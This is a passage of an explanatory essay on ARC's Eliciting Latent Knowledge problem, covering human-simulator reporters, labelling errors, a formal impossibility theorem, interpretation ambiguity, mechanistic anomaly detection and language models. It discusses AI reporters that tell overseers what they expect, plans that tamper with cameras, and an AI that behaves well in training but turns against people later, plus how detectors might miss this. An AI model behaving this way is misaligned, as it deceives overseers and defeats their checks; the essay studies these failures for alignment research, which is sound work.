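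Christiano and colleagues propose several ways to reduce the problem. Trainers could penalise an answer only if it is clearly worse than some alternative, which would spare honest answers that differ from a labeller's arbitrary choice. An AI critic could point out how the labeller might be wrong, so that people give labels only when they remain confident. Trainers could also look for the few examples that most strongly push the reporter towards simulating a human, and relabel or discard them. ARC thinks error rates as low as one in a billion might be achievable.

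If the reporter could learn from fewer labels, a higher error rate would also be acceptable. If 10,000 labels were enough, for example, an error rate well below one in 10,000 would be low enough. An obvious way to speed up learning is to let the reporter share parameters with the predictor, but ARC worries that this could favour simulation.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI alignment, considered labelling mistakes more important than ARC does, and expected them to cause trouble for sufficiently powerful AI. ARC treats them as a secondary problem because nobody can say how many are tolerable without knowing how strongly training favours the translator when the labels are perfect. That order makes sense for theoretical work, but a developer will almost certainly have labelling mistakes, whereas the enormous predictor is hypothetical. A sceptic who expects ordinary training to produce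 honesty therefore has to deal with the mistakes first.

### Rewarding answers that vary

Some entrants in ARC's contest looked for another difference between the reporters. The human simulator gives the same answer whether the diamond is safe or a thief has faked the footage perfectly, while the direct translator's answers differ. ARC explains that this suggests rewarding reporters whose answers are hard to predict, or whose answers change when the predictor's internal state does.

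ARC's counterexample is a human simulator that uses the predictor's state as a random seed, a starting value for generating apparently random choices. Suppose a person watching the footage would give a 99 per cent chance that the diamond is safe and a 1 per cent chance that it is gone. The simulator uses the seed to answer "safe" 99 per cent of the time and "gone" 1 per cent of the time. Its answers vary with the predictor's state, as the reward requires, but it gives the answer "gone" equally often whether or not anyone has taken the diamond.

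ARC states this counterexample for cases where the human simulator is so much simpler and faster than the translator that it remains so even with a random choice added. Another group of entrants proposed detecting a simulator by how easily it could be adapted to predict other human behaviour. ARC replied with a deliberately scrambled simulator that resists adaptation, again assuming that simulation was much simpler and faster to begin with. If the sceptic is right about simplicity, both replies are much weaker.

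A real reporter might also combine the two strategies. In discussing proposals to compress the predictor's state, the Alignment Research Center expected that the best method in practice would translate in some places and imitate humans in others. A penalty on description length doesn't necessarily favour such a mixture. Suppose translation takes 100 bits for each of 900 concepts and 50,000 bits for each of another 100, while a human simulator takes 1,000,000 bits. Translating everything takes 5,090,000 bits. Translating the easy concepts and simulating a human for the rest takes 1,090,000, but simulating a human for everything takes 1,000,000. Once the reporter contains the human model, translating even the easy concepts adds to its length. The sceptic therefore has to show more than that most concepts are easy to find. A penalty on running time could favour the mixture, because looking up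 an easy concept may be much faster than simulating a person.

### Short descriptions that are hard to learn

Many people feel that "what is actually true" should be simple to specify, and Gao credits Collin Burns, a machine learning researcher, with an argument that in one sense it is. A list of correct answers to questions that humans can't yet answer, such as whether the Riemann hypothesis is true, could in principle distinguish a reporter that gives the truth from one that gives human opinion. If each yes-or-no answer eliminates half the remaining candidates, thirty answers are enough to pick one out of about a billion. The honest reporter therefore has a short specification, even though nobody can write it down today.

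Gao accepts that this may be right for Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given result, but he doesn't think it helps much. The solution to a hard problem has a description no longer than the problem statement plus an instruction to search for the answer. The search could take an immense amount of computation, and the answer could still be very large when written out as a neural network. Gao compares this to a person sitting beside a computer that simulates a room molecule by molecule. The person may fully understand that you want to know what is actually happening in the room, but still has to work it out from the molecules, which is difficult.

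In one of ARC's more promising ideas, Christiano and colleagues suggest describing diamond by a few facts, such as that it is rare, hard and sparkly and occurs in the earth's mantle, and then searching for a function of the predictor's state that fits them. A few facts may be enough to identify diamond, so this description could be shorter than a human model containing everything people know about it. The idea faces a similar difficulty, because the human simulator's answers also fit these facts. The search needs some way to exclude it, and ARC isn't sure that a simple one exists.

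A more general objection to arguing from description length is that gradient descent does not simply select the shortest solution. The solution it reaches depends on the starting point, the architecture and which partial solutions reduce the loss early on. The usual penalties don't measure length in bits either. ARC's pseudocode represents complexity by the sum of the squared weights, so one weight of 10 is penalised as much as a hundred weights of 1, although the hundred weights would normally take more bits to write down. Stopping training early favours solutions that the network learns quickly, which are not always the shortest.

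This weakens both sides' arguments. Even if a sceptic shows that the translator has the shorter description, training may not find it. Gao points out that if translation is complex and no training case requires it, the network may never learn the necessary machinery. Similarly, ARC's example of a large predictor shows that simulation can have the shorter description, but not that gradient descent would build a whole human model inside the reporter. ARC doesn't have to show this under its worst-case standard, but anyone who wants to forecast the result of training does, and the theoretical arguments so far don't provide such a forecast.

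### A formal version of the problem

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) restates ELK using causal influence diagrams. These are Bayes nets whose arrows represent cause and effect, with added nodes for an agent's decisions and the utility that training rewards. The agent's decision is its answer to a question about some variable Y. A variable is observable for the agent if it feeds directly into the decision, and latent otherwise. The developers have their own observable and latent variables, and their feedback can't depend directly on variables that are latent for them.

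An answer is truthful if it gives the actual value of Y. It is honest if it gives the value that the agent itself considers most probable. In symbols, the answer y is honest if, for every alternative y′,

Pr(Y = y | o) ≥ Pr(Y = y′ | o)

where o is what the agent observes and the probabilities come from the agent's own model of the world. A football referee who relies on linesmen with 99 per cent accuracy, and repeats one of their rare mistakes, is honest but not truthful.

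Friedl and colleagues then prove conditions under which honesty and truthfulness coincide. The agent's observations must determine the true value of Y, and the agent must be capable enough to have learned an accurate model of its environment. Its best guesses are then always correct, so its honest policies are exactly the truthful ones. The proof covers almost all environments in which the best decision depends on the state of the world and the decision affects only the reward. Rewarding truthfulness is also useful when the agent is less well informed, because if an infallible checker rewards correct answers, the agent does best by giving its honest best guess, even when that guess may be wrong.

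In practice, evaluators make mistakes. An evaluation simulator is an agent that gives the answer the evaluator would judge correct, and ARC's human simulator is one example. Friedl and colleagues prove that if the evaluator makes mistakes during training that the agent can learn to predict, every agent that is optimal for the training reward is an evaluation simulator. They also prove that if the evaluator makes mistakes only outside training, training may still produce an evaluation simulator, provided the training strategy is indifferent between agents that perform optimally in training.

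The proof of the second result compares two rewards, one for saying what is true and one for agreeing with the evaluator. Both favour the same behaviour until the evaluator makes a mistake. The paper's example is an agent that learns to judge computer code from an engineer's labels, which are all correct. The agent may learn to recognise correct code or to predict the engineer's verdict, and the difference appears only when the code contains bugs too subtle for the engineer to notice.

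The theorem makes precise ARC's claim that correct labels alone can't guarantee honesty, but it doesn't support either side on simplicity. Friedl and colleagues call a strategy indifferent between two agents if, for all the developers know, it may produce either of them. The sceptic claims that real training is not indifferent, because translation is easier to learn, and a result that assumes indifference can't refute that. The theorem also gives no probability that training will produce a simulator. It only rules out certainty that training will produce an honest model, which is a weaker conclusion than the paper's title suggests.

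The formal model also leaves out ARC's reason for thinking that translation may be complex. Friedl and colleagues assume that the agent and the developers describe the world with the same variables, so nobody has to work out, for example, which arrangements of atoms count as a diamond. They acknowledge that this sets aside ontology mismatch, the difference between a model's concepts and human ones. Their result about labelling mistakes applies only to agents that are exactly optimal for the training reward. A developer who penalises complexity accepts a slightly higher loss for a simpler reporter, so a simple enough translator could still be selected despite a few labelling mistakes.

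## Whether a real network contains a separate predictor with definite beliefs

Friedl and colleagues give their agent a probability for every value of every variable, so it is always clear which answer the agent considers most likely. Nobody gets such a list from a trained neural network. They get weights and activations, and have to work out which of these, if any, amount to beliefs. Critics doubt that this is always possible, for several different reasons:

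- A network may have no boundary between working out what is happening and producing its output, which would leave the reporter with no obvious place to read from.
- It may represent the same fact in several places, and the versions may contradict each other.
- It may represent something without believing it, as a person does when keeping track of somebody else's mistake.

### Where the reporter should read

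Training scores only the final prediction, so the network need not infer what is happening in the room before it starts generating the video, as ARC imagines it does. A network could, for example, copy most of the next frame from the last one in its early layers and use its later layers to infer which parts of the picture a thief will change. It would then have no layer at which it had finished inferring the state of the room but not yet started generating the video.

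A developer can build a network that separates what it infers from what it outputs. In an appendix, Christiano and colleagues describe the predictor as a variational autoencoder, a type of model that encodes what it infers as a list of numbers, z, before producing any output. One part of the model guesses z from the opening video and the actions. Another infers z again with the later video included, and a third produces the later video from z. Training penalises differences between the two versions of z, as well as bad forecasts. The reporter reads only z, so the design determines where to look for the predictor's beliefs. But the part that produces the video may itself be a large network that does some of the reasoning, in which case a number in z might be an intermediate result rather than a conclusion.

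The predictor may also build further predictors. After identifying the objects in a room, it might train a small special-purpose model to simulate how they interact, and this inner model could have latent knowledge of its own. The reporter would need to learn an inner reporter for each new input, and it might learn one that copies human answers. Christiano and colleagues suggest letting people examine the inner model during training, or asking the AI for evidence that its inner reporter is good. They also consider doing nothing and hoping that a solution for the outer model carries over, but are fairly sceptical of that.

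ARC expects a realistic AI to contain a "complicated and fuzzy mess" of such models. It sees no particular reason why this should make ELK impossible, and has put the messy case aside until someone solves the simple one. This order is sensible, but a solution for ARC's single predictor could still be some way from a solution for a real network.

### Shiller's two challenges

Derek Shiller starts with an assumption generous to ARC, that the forecasting AI stores explicit representations, somewhat like sentences in a book. The reporter must find these representations in the network, interpret them, and use them to answer questions in English. It must also tell which of them the AI believes, by which Shiller means roughly that the AI relies on them directly when it makes decisions. He calls this the right representation challenge.

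An AI that guards a diamond may have good reason to store sentences it doesn't believe. It might keep track of what the thief thinks is happening, what a guard thinks, and what other would-be thieves will later conclude. If it is very careful, it might also simulate what another superintelligent AI would think if it had access to the same sensors. This simulated observer would agree with the real AI nearly all the time. A reporter could therefore learn to answer the training questions correctly by reading the observer's opinions instead of the real AI's beliefs.

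The AI might also consist of specialised sub-agents with beliefs of their own, so that what the whole AI believes depends on all of them. Shiller compares this to working out what the US Senate believes. At the time, asking Senator Joe Manchin was a good method, but Shiller warned that it might stop working in 2023. A reporter might similarly read only one reliable sub-agent. Even if it tried to combine them all, many ways of doing so may be good but not quite right.

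Training could easily miss the difference. If a sub-agent disagrees with the whole AI in one case out of 100,000, the chance that 10,000 random training cases include no disagreement is 0.99999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 90 per cent. More data would help, unless the disagreements occur only in situations that the trainers can't label.

Neither of these bad reporters has to be a human simulator. The imaginary observer may understand transistors much better than any person, so a penalty for simulating people might not affect it.

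Shiller's other challenge concerns beliefs that an AI doesn't represent explicitly. Films rarely state how much time has passed between two scenes, but viewers can usually tell whether it was an hour or several weeks. Shiller calls this kind of inference creative interpretation. A reporter will probably need to do some of it, because an AI is unlikely to represent everything it knows explicitly. But the reporter might do too much, deciphering a few easy representations and guessing the rest, much as a student who skipped a few chapters can still write a plausible book report by guessing what must have happened. People can distinguish interpreting a novel from guessing what it says, but nobody knows how to make that distinction for a system they don't understand.

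It is also unclear how much work a reporter may do before it stops reporting what the AI knows and starts finding things out. The predictor might represent the diamond's position and the positions of the walls, but not whether the diamond is inside them. A definition by Abram Demski, an alignment researcher, makes knowledge a matter of degree. An agent has L-knowledge of an answer if it could run some program that always finds the correct answer, and

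program length + log₂(running time) ≤ L

If the program is 6 units long and runs for 8 units of time, the agent has 9-knowledge, because 6 + log₂ 8 = 9. L is small for a fact that the agent only has to look up, and very large for the factors of an enormous number, even if the agent knows a method for finding them. The definition puts these cases on one scale, but a developer would still have to choose the largest L that counts as a belief.

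Shiller calls both challenges somewhat speculative, but defends them on the grounds that ARC wants a solution for the worst case. The right representation challenge is probably less speculative than he suggests. Any system that predicts people has to represent some of their mistaken beliefs, and language models have to do this for the authors and characters whose words they continue.

### Many interpretations of the same network

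Another critic, approaching ELK as a logician, argues that an honest translator would not be enough. In logic, an interpretation gives each word of a language something to refer to, and the same sentences can be true under many interpretations. The critic treats the trainers' answers as the sentences and the parts of the predictor's network as the things words can refer to. Gradient descent then searches for a dictionary, from English words to parts of the network, that makes the training answers true. The intended dictionary links "diamond" to whatever represents diamonds, but a scrambled one might link it to whatever represents eggs, if that fits the answers equally well.

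Suppose the predictor has two internal features, p and q, each either on or off. Unknown to the trainers, p tracks whether the diamond is on its pedestal, and q tracks whether anything of the diamond's weight is there. One dictionary translates "the diamond is in place" as p, and another translates it as q.

| Case | p | q | Training answer | Answer using p | Answer using q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
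| Nothing happens | On | On | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A trapdoor stops the thief | On | On | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The thief takes the diamond | Off | Off | No | No | No |
| The thief leaves a pebble of the same weight | Off | On | (not in training) | No | Yes |

Both dictionaries make every training answer true, but they disagree about the pebble. The dictionary that uses q isn't simulating a human either, since a person watching the camera would notice the pebble.

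Two features can form four patterns, and the training cases fix the answer for only two of them. The answer for each of the others could be yes or no, so 2² = 4 rules fit the data. With n features there are 2ⁿ patterns, and if training covers m of them, the number of rules that fit is

2^(2ⁿ − m)

With ten features and 1,000 of the 1,024 patterns covered, 2²⁴ rules, or nearly 17 million, fit the data. Most of these rules contain arbitrary exceptions, so a complexity penalty would disfavor them. The critic agrees that more data and such penalties will remove most coincidences, because few things in the physical world match each other exactly.

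Some bad dictionaries might remain. If the predictor contains a model of the trainer, the translator could link "the diamond is in place" to the part that represents what the trainer will say. The critic also imagines a translator that works out the trainer's answer and then invents a dictionary that interprets the network so that this answer is true. The critic calls this translator a Gödelizer, after Kurt Gödel, who proved that any consistent set of sentences in first-order logic is true under some interpretation.

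Training seems unlikely to produce a Gödelizer. Once it has worked out what the trainer will say, it doesn't need to construct a dictionary, so a penalty on complexity or running time should favour an ordinary human simulator. The critic admits that the Gödelizer sounds contrived, but thinks a network might learn to construct such dictionaries without separately simulating the trainer. The simpler argument doesn't depend on whether a Gödelizer would arise. Agreement with the trainers' answers doesn't tie a word to any particular part of the network, so a developer needs another way to establish that link.

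The critic proposes training the reporter on answers from experts in mechanistic interpretability, who would label parts of the network directly. The experts could also trace each concept from when it first appears in training. "Neptune" refers to the planet partly because astronomers gave it that name in 1846 and later speakers passed the name on. A concept's history might likewise help determine what it means inside a network. The proposal would require much better interpretability than existed when the critic wrote, and the reporter would copy any systematic mistakes the experts made.

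### ARC's criteria for knowledge

ARC has no formal definition of knowledge and doesn't really expect one before somebody solves the problem. Christiano and colleagues instead list features of a case which together strongly suggest that a model knew the better answer. Suppose a thief replaces the diamond with a glass copy whose coating will go cloudy after an hour. The predictor correctly forecasts the cloudy picture, but the reporter says that the diamond is still in the vault. ARC's criteria apply as follows:

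1. The question is clearly about something in the real world, in this case the location of the diamond.
2. The two answers are very different. "In the vault" and "in the thief's car" are not close estimates of the same quantity.
3. The location has observable effects that people roughly understand. A real diamond would stay clear.
4. The AI understands how people talk about diamonds, including hypothetical thefts, and it would answer correctly in cases where people can tell where the diamond is.
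5. The location matters to the predictor's loss, because the best forecast for a real diamond differs from the best forecast for the copy.
6. Some feature of the predictor's computation reliably follows the diamond's location, and the predictor forecasts better because of it.
7. That feature makes a difference in this particular case. The cloudy forecast has a much lower loss than it would have if the diamond were still there.

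These criteria answer some of the objections. The network needs only a feature that follows the diamond's location and improves the forecast, not a sentence about the theft. A representation of what the thief believes wouldn't qualify if the thief can be wrong, and neither would q, because the pebble leaves it on.

However, ARC can apply the criteria because its breaker decides how the imagined predictor works. ARC concedes that it doesn't know how to define or test the criteria in an arbitrary situation. Someone with a real network would struggle to check whether a feature still tracks the diamond's location during a plan that nobody understands, because they wouldn't know where the diamond was.

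Another critic objects to tying knowledge to the predictor's loss. Suppose the thief puts a perfect screen in front of the camera, and nothing behind it ever affects the footage again. If a predictor knows only what helps it forecast the footage, it no longer knows where the diamond is, even if it represents the location. ARC can reply that its criteria are not necessary conditions for knowledge, and that the predictor still needs to know about the screen. But a perfectly faked picture is then a poor test of whether the predictor knows that the diamond is gone, and it would be safer to ask whether the camera is showing the room.

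ARC's main defence is that these doubtful cases can wait, because every method it has considered fails in some case where people can recognise the knowledge. For now it relies on human judgement, and it would count it as significant progress if a method worked so well that the only dispute left was whether the AI "really knew".

This is a good reply to someone who wants a definition before work starts. It is a weaker reply to Shiller, because the reporter he describes can fail even when the AI has a definite belief. His challenge is better understood as describing another way ELK can go wrong than as a reason to think the problem makes no sense.

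### Questions with a clear answer

Charlie Steiner, a commenter on ARC's work, worried that whether something is "the same diamond" depends on the human's model of the world. An AI that models the world as particles may have no fact about sameness to report. Christiano and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which the AI models the world as constantly changing fields and its overseers think about solid objects. If someone asks whether this is the chair she was sitting on a minute ago, ARC wants the AI to answer yes, because "it is the same chair" is the human's explanation of why the chair looks the same at 7:06 as it did at 7:05.

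If someone has secretly swapped the chair for an identical one, that explanation is wrong, because the chair looks the same only because somebody picked a matching replacement. The AI doesn't have to settle what makes a chair the same chair. It has to distinguish the ordinary story of how things came to look this way from the alternatives. This is the idea behind narrow elicitation, and ARC applies it to several borderline cases:

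- An AI assembles a strawberry from scratch. ARC doesn't expect a correct answer to whether it is really a strawberry, but it does expect one to whether it grew on a strawberry plant.
- The overseers believe that bad air, or "miasma", causes flu. If ten guests fall ill after a party, ARC would like the AI to say that miasma was present, because something real is causing the pattern they have in mind. If a poisoner worked through the guest list, the AI should say that it wasn't. ARC would not use such a case against a method, because the overseers' idea of miasma is too vague.
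- Tiny machines in someone's neurons influence him in ways that look random to other people. ARC doesn't expect narrow elicitation to reveal them.

ARC thinks there is a good chance that narrow questions are enough for safety. It should be obvious whether people are alive and healthy, unless something has already gone wrong. People who are safe can leave the harder questions to their future selves.

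The logician gives an example that complicates this. In 1763 nobody knew that "jade" covers two minerals, jadeite and nephrite. Suppose an AI at that time turns a lump of jadeite into nephrite, and the owner asks whether her jade is still in the vault. "Yes" is correct in her language, but she would eventually have found out that only jadeite mattered to her. The logician would want the reporter to add that its answer leaves out details she can't yet understand.

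ARC explicitly accepts that important events may happen beyond human understanding, so the jade is not a counterexample under its rules. Restricting ELK to clear questions makes the research easier, but users can't always tell which of their questions are clear. The owner, for example, can't know that hers is ambiguous.

### What small networks know

A reader asked whether we know all the latent knowledge of any existing model, such as a small language model. Someone replying on ARC's side thought we don't, at least for any network that is small but interesting. The replies also suggested that ELK, as ARC states it, only starts to apply to fairly smart models that can talk about hypothetical cases. It is harder to say what a less capable model "really knows", so ARC uses very capable models in its counterexamples.

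Christiano thought that linear and logistic regression have no latent knowledge, but that a three-layer network has some even if every layer is linear, as does a two-layer network that solves many related problems. For example, a linear network might take measurements x of a stone and predict its price, its postage and how fast it will sink. It computes hidden values h = Bx and then predictions y = Ah, where A and B are the network's weight matrices. The hidden values might include the stone's weight, although the network never outputs it.

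But for any invertible matrix M,

y = Ah = (AM⁻¹)(Mh)

A network with hidden values Mh makes the same predictions, and M can spread the weight across several numbers. So even here, "the network knows the weight" can't simply mean that one of its numbers stands for the weight. It could mean that some easy calculation recovers the weight, but then we again have to decide how much calculation to allow. Christiano also thought that what such networks know was an important conceptual question.

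If ARC is right about this, the objection that networks lack definite beliefs is strongest for small models, which are also the easiest to study. An experiment on a small model might fail to find a belief because the method is bad or because there is no clear belief to find.

### Asking whether the diamond appears for the normal reason

In 2022 ARC proposed to ask why the predictor forecasts a diamond instead of what it believes about one. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* describes the plan, which goes roughly like this:

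1. Collect many situations in which the diamond appears on camera because it really is there.
2. Find an explanation, based on the model's weights and inputs, of why it forecasts a diamond in these situations.
3. When the model forecasts a diamond in a new situation, test whether the same explanation still applies.
4. If it doesn't, treat the forecast as suspicious.

In ARC's illustration, the diamond normally stays on camera because the camera picks up light from a stable arrangement of atoms. If a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames, the picture stays the same even though the arrangement of atoms changed. An atom-for-atom replica doesn't fit the normal explanation either, because a diamond normally persists by withstanding small disturbances, and the swap is a huge disturbance carefully designed to leave everything looking the same. ARC suggests defining "nobody stole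 the diamond" as the diamond staying on camera for the normal reason. This largely answers Steiner's worry, though people still choose the examples that determine what is normal.

To state this more generally, let f(x) be some property of the model's output on input x, such as how strongly it predicts that the diamond will appear safe. Let E[f] be its average over the trusted situations. For a new input x*, the question is how much of

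f(x*) − E[f]

comes from the same causes that make f vary in the trusted situations. Suppose the average is 0.60 and the new value is 0.95. If stronger locks and clumsier thieves account for 0.33 of the 0.35 difference, the forecast looks normal. If they account for only 0.05, most of the difference has some other cause. This is not ordinary anomaly detection, which looks for strange inputs. A model may process a strange input in the usual way, or a familiar-looking one in an unusual way.

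In one toy problem that ARC suggests, a program draws lines, circles and squares, and a detector has learned to notice a square near the centre of the image. The detector usually fires because the program has drawn a square, but occasionally it fires because four separate lines happen to form one. A successful method would use the activations to tell these cases apart, without anyone having to decide what the detector believes about squares.

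This avoids much of the objection. An explanation can cover the whole computation, so it doesn't need a boundary between understanding and output. It also doesn't need to separate the AI's own beliefs from those of a sub-agent or a simulated thief, because it treats them all only as causes of the forecast. Nor does it require finding the part of the network that means "diamond".

However, the explanations are ambiguous in a similar way. The normal reason might be that the vault's defences worked, or that this type of lock held against this type of drill. Both fit the trusted situations, but they give different results when a robber brings a new drill, as the two dictionaries did for the pebble.

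### Obstacles to the newer plan

When the Alignment Research Center (ARC) proposed this plan, it had no adequate account of what an explanation is. It was working on one, but thought there was a good chance that finding explanations for the relevant behaviour would be impossible. Having an explanation might not be enough either, because telling two causes of the same behaviour apart might take too much computation. ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* is about this difficulty.

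David Matolcsi, who worked as a theoretical researcher at ARC for a little more than a year, explains in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025) why he became sceptical of its research plans. One of his doubts is that anomaly detection may flag harmless events just because they are new. Suppose the trusted situations never involve nanobots, but then a robber attacks with a swarm of them and the AI saves the diamond with a swarm of its own. The camera still shows the diamond because it is still in the vault, but nanobots kept it there, which is not the usual reason. Matolcsi finds it hard to believe that any method will count this as normal and still count camera tampering as abnormal.

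He suspects that even an unfamiliar drilling machine could set off a false alarm, while others at ARC expected this only from more outlandish events. He isn't sure the disagreement is meaningful, because nobody has anything close to a working algorithm.

The frequency of each kind of plan would matter a great deal in practice. If one plan in a million involves tampering and one in a thousand is harmless but new, a detector that flags both will raise about 1,000 false alarms for every real one. The owners can't tell which alarms are false by checking the footage, because it looks fine in both cases.

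ARC's proposed solution is that tampering tends to be fragile. If someone removes half the actions from an honest plan, the thief may get the diamond, but the cameras will agree that it is gone. If someone removes half the actions from a tampering plan, one camera may show a diamond while another shows an empty pedestal. Contradictory pictures would therefore be a sign of tampering. A plan with 40 actions has 2⁴⁰ subsets, or about a trillion, but Matolcsi expects that an efficient search could probably deal with this. His other objections are harder to meet:

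- Nobody has worked out how to remove parts of an explanation, as opposed to parts of a plan. If "gravity is constant" is part of why the vault works, it isn't clear what the cameras would show without it.
- An AI might hire people to tamper with the cameras. Half of such a plan might achieve nothing at all, without producing contradictory pictures.
- The robber might attack the cameras too. An honest AI that carried out only half its plan would then defend only some of them, so its plan would look like tampering. ARC acknowledges this weakness and has no solution to it.

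ARC has often worked on an easier version, in which a slow, trusted model defines the right answer and the task is to notice when a faster model departs from it. This removes the confusion about what counts as an anomaly, but Matolcsi doubts that it helps much with finding one. For example, a strong chess program will often choose the same move as a search through every possible continuation, but he can't imagine how anyone would match the program's activations to steps in that search.

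ARC also hoped that the method would catch an AI that behaves well in training and turns against people later. Matolcsi objects that such an AI may do both for the same reason, to gain power in the long run. A commenter on the forum version of *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* raised a related worry that the typical important case would be an AI that wants to do things for unusual reasons.

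*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025) tested simpler detectors, which use a language model's internal features to flag cases that differ substantially from those in training. Some detectors worked well on some tasks, but none worked well on all of them. These detectors don't first find an explanation in ARC's sense, so the results are only weak evidence about ARC's plan.

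Someone at ARC replied to Matolcsi that, in their personal opinion, the best argument for ARC's research doesn't depend on the plan he criticised. They hoped to develop a formal theory of heuristic arguments that works convincingly on neural networks, and thought it would quite likely be useful for something. That may be true, but it is a much weaker claim than saying the theory will solve ELK.

According to the Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, which gives only its author's views, Matolcsi's critique also predates much of what is now central to the research. The newer plan is to watch a model during training, detect structure as it forms, and use that structure to estimate how the model will behave. This is somewhat like the logician's advice to follow concepts from their first appearance. If the estimates are accurate enough to reveal dangerous behaviour,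 deciding which parts of the finished network are beliefs would also become less important.

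## Whether the framing fits models trained on human text

ARC's SmartVault predictor forecasts what a camera will show, whereas a language model forecasts text. Given a passage, it assigns a probability to every possible next word or part of a word. Developers first train it on an enormous amount of mostly human-written text, a stage called pre-training. ARC's terms can describe such a model, but some of the parts they name are in different places than in SmartVault.

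| Part of the set-up | SmartVault | Language model trained only on text |
|---|---|---|
| What the predictor observes | The opening video and the proposed actions | The text so far |
| What it predicts | The later video | The text that follows, much of it human statements |
| Where the reporter sits | In a second output that reads the predictor's internal state | Usually in the same output, whenever the text so far ends with a question |
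| What the hidden facts are | Events that the camera doesn't show, such as a theft | Whatever lies behind the text: what happened, what the writer believes, whether a claim is true |
| Where human opinion comes in | In the labels that train the reporter | In those labels and throughout the predictor's own training data |

In the vault story, the predictor forecasts camera footage, which would look the same whatever the people watching and labeling it thought. A language model instead forecasts what people write. When a passage ends with a question, the model's task is to predict the answer a person would write next. A human simulator is therefore the correct solution to the predictor's own task, whereas in the vault story it is a fault in the reporter.

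*ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* describes a model that says a broken mirror brings seven years of bad luck, but might well call this a superstition if asked whether it was true. Both answers are good predictions of human text, because people who write about broken mirrors often mention bad luck, and people who write about whether the superstition is true usually deny it. EleutherAI, a research group that has worked on ELK in language models, also points out that the most likely continuation of a text isn't always the most truthful one, and that a model that samples its words may not even produce the most likely one.

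Another difficulty is that the same network both predicts and answers. In their formal problem statement, Christiano and colleagues ask for a model that can answer questions after producing its other outputs. This assumes that questions for the reporter can be told apart from the rest of the input. But in a language model's input, the words "What happens if you break a mirror?" may come from a book of folklore that the model should continue, or from somebody who wants to know. Developers can mark the difference or add a separate output that reads the network's internal state, and the problem statement allows any architecture and any training loss. This part of the misfit can therefore be fixed, but simply typing a question into a text predictor doesn't fix it.

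The hidden facts also differ, because the truth of a written claim affects a text predictor's loss only if later text depends on it. A model that notices a wrong measurement in a lab report will better predict a correction three pages later, but the rest of a horoscope probably reads the same whether or not one of its claims is false. One of ARC's criteria for knowledge is that the fact matters to the predictor's loss. Measurements, match results and program outputs meet this criterion more easily than popular superstitions do.

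### Why human text may make the problem easier

A critic can conclude from this comparison that a language model's concepts may need only a short translation into human terms. ARC's hard cases involve a predictor whose concepts are very unlike ours, such as one that represents the vault as atoms or fields. A model trained on language learns human concepts along with the data, because representing diamonds roughly as people do helps it predict how they use the word "diamond" in jewellers' catalogues, geology papers and crime reports.

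Christiano and colleagues at ARC think it is "certainly possible" that language models mostly use the same concepts as people, and that researchers only have to find them. They also think a deep mismatch between a model's concepts of physics and ours is unlikely, although many of their examples involve one.

A text predictor may also have little knowledge that no human has. The direct translator and the human simulator give different answers only where people would be wrong, and the model learned most of what it knows from people. When it knows more than the person asking, someone else can usually check the answer.

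Paul Christiano's *Experimentally evaluating whether honesty generalizes* (2021) proposes an experiment that uses this gap. A model such as GPT-3, an early large language model from OpenAI, has learned to predict both English and French without a large set of translations. Its trainers can look up grammar and definitions but can't judge tone, so they train it to answer English questions only about grammar and definitions. Bilingual speakers then test whether it also answers accurately about tone. The model must have learned something about tone, because it uses tone to predict the next word. Christiano put the chance of a strong positive result at about 50 per cent. He expected that models would eventually tell people what they want to hear, but that models like GPT-3 would not.

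His biggest concern was that the test might be too easy. The pre-training data contains text close to honest explanations of French sentences but not to convincing nonsense about them, so it may favour honesty. This advantage disappears for tasks that no human understands, because nobody has written honest explanations of them. He therefore suggested also testing a system that plays the strategy game StarCraft and has never read anything about it.

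A model trained on text can learn things the writers didn't know. Christiano and colleagues think a future version of AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, might cost much less to train than a model that can also explain why a protein folds as it does. Similarly, a language model trained on thousands of medical case reports could learn a pattern that none of the doctors noticed, and be unable to explain it in their terms.

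ARC also imagines an AI that makes long-term predictions from "alien principles about memes and sociology", without referring to anyone's beliefs or preferences. ARC doesn't present this as a case about language models, but it fits them fairly well, because their task is to predict what people will write and such principles might be an efficient way to do it.

A model's fluency in human language is only weak evidence that it uses human concepts internally. ARC notes that researchers can recognise some structures in a large language model but not many others, and that models may become harder to understand as they surpass people. Evidence that larger models have more human-like concepts than smaller ones would be encouraging, but the trend could reverse before models become dangerous.

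### Why human text may make the problem harder

Training on human text can also be a reason for pessimism, because predicting that text requires detailed knowledge of what people believe and how they answer questions. A reporter could reuse that knowledge to give the answers people expect, whereas it may need new machinery to translate the network's internal representations into language. Christiano gives this as one reason for worry in *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization* (2021).

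Suppose, using invented numbers, that a human simulator takes 1,000,000 bits to describe if it has to build its own model of people. If the predictor already contains such a model, the reporter only has to specify where it is and whom to imitate, which might take 1,000 bits.

| Reporter | Length in bits |
|---|---|
| Human simulator that builds its own model of people | 1,000,000 |
| Human simulator that points to the predictor's model of people | 1,000 |
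| Direct translator with 1,000 concepts at 100 bits each | 100,000 |
| Direct translator that uses one shared truth feature | 500 |

The translator with 1,000 concepts is a tenth as long as the first simulator and a hundred times as long as the second. Narrower questions would make it shorter than the second simulator only if they involved fewer than 10 concepts.

The last row shows the optimist's reply. A network that predicts text about diamonds, thieves and vaults already has to represent what the sentences mean. If it also has a single feature that marks sentences on any subject as true or false, the reporter only has to find that feature and doesn't need a dictionary of concepts. That reporter takes 500 bits, which is shorter than either simulator.

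However, this lead is narrow. If each predictable labelling mistake again adds 20 bits to the translator's total, 25 mistakes cancel its 500-bit advantage, or one mistake per 400 labels in a set of 10,000. It would take nearly 50,000 mistakes to cancel the same translator's advantage over a simulator that had to build its own model of people. The pointer might also take fewer than 1,000 bits if "what most people would say" is as prominent in the network as truth is.

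Answers in ordinary language may give the simulator another advantage. A commenter on *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization* observed that a question usually has many correct wordings, and that predicting which one a person will choose takes a fairly good understanding of how they think. If there are eight equally good wordings, a reporter that can't predict which one the labeller prefers loses log₂ 8 = 3 bits per answer, or 30,000 bits over 10,000 answers. Penalising only answers that are clearly worse than an alternative would remove this disadvantage. A reporter could also copy a labeller's style without copying their beliefs, by taking its facts from the truth feature and its wording from the model of people.

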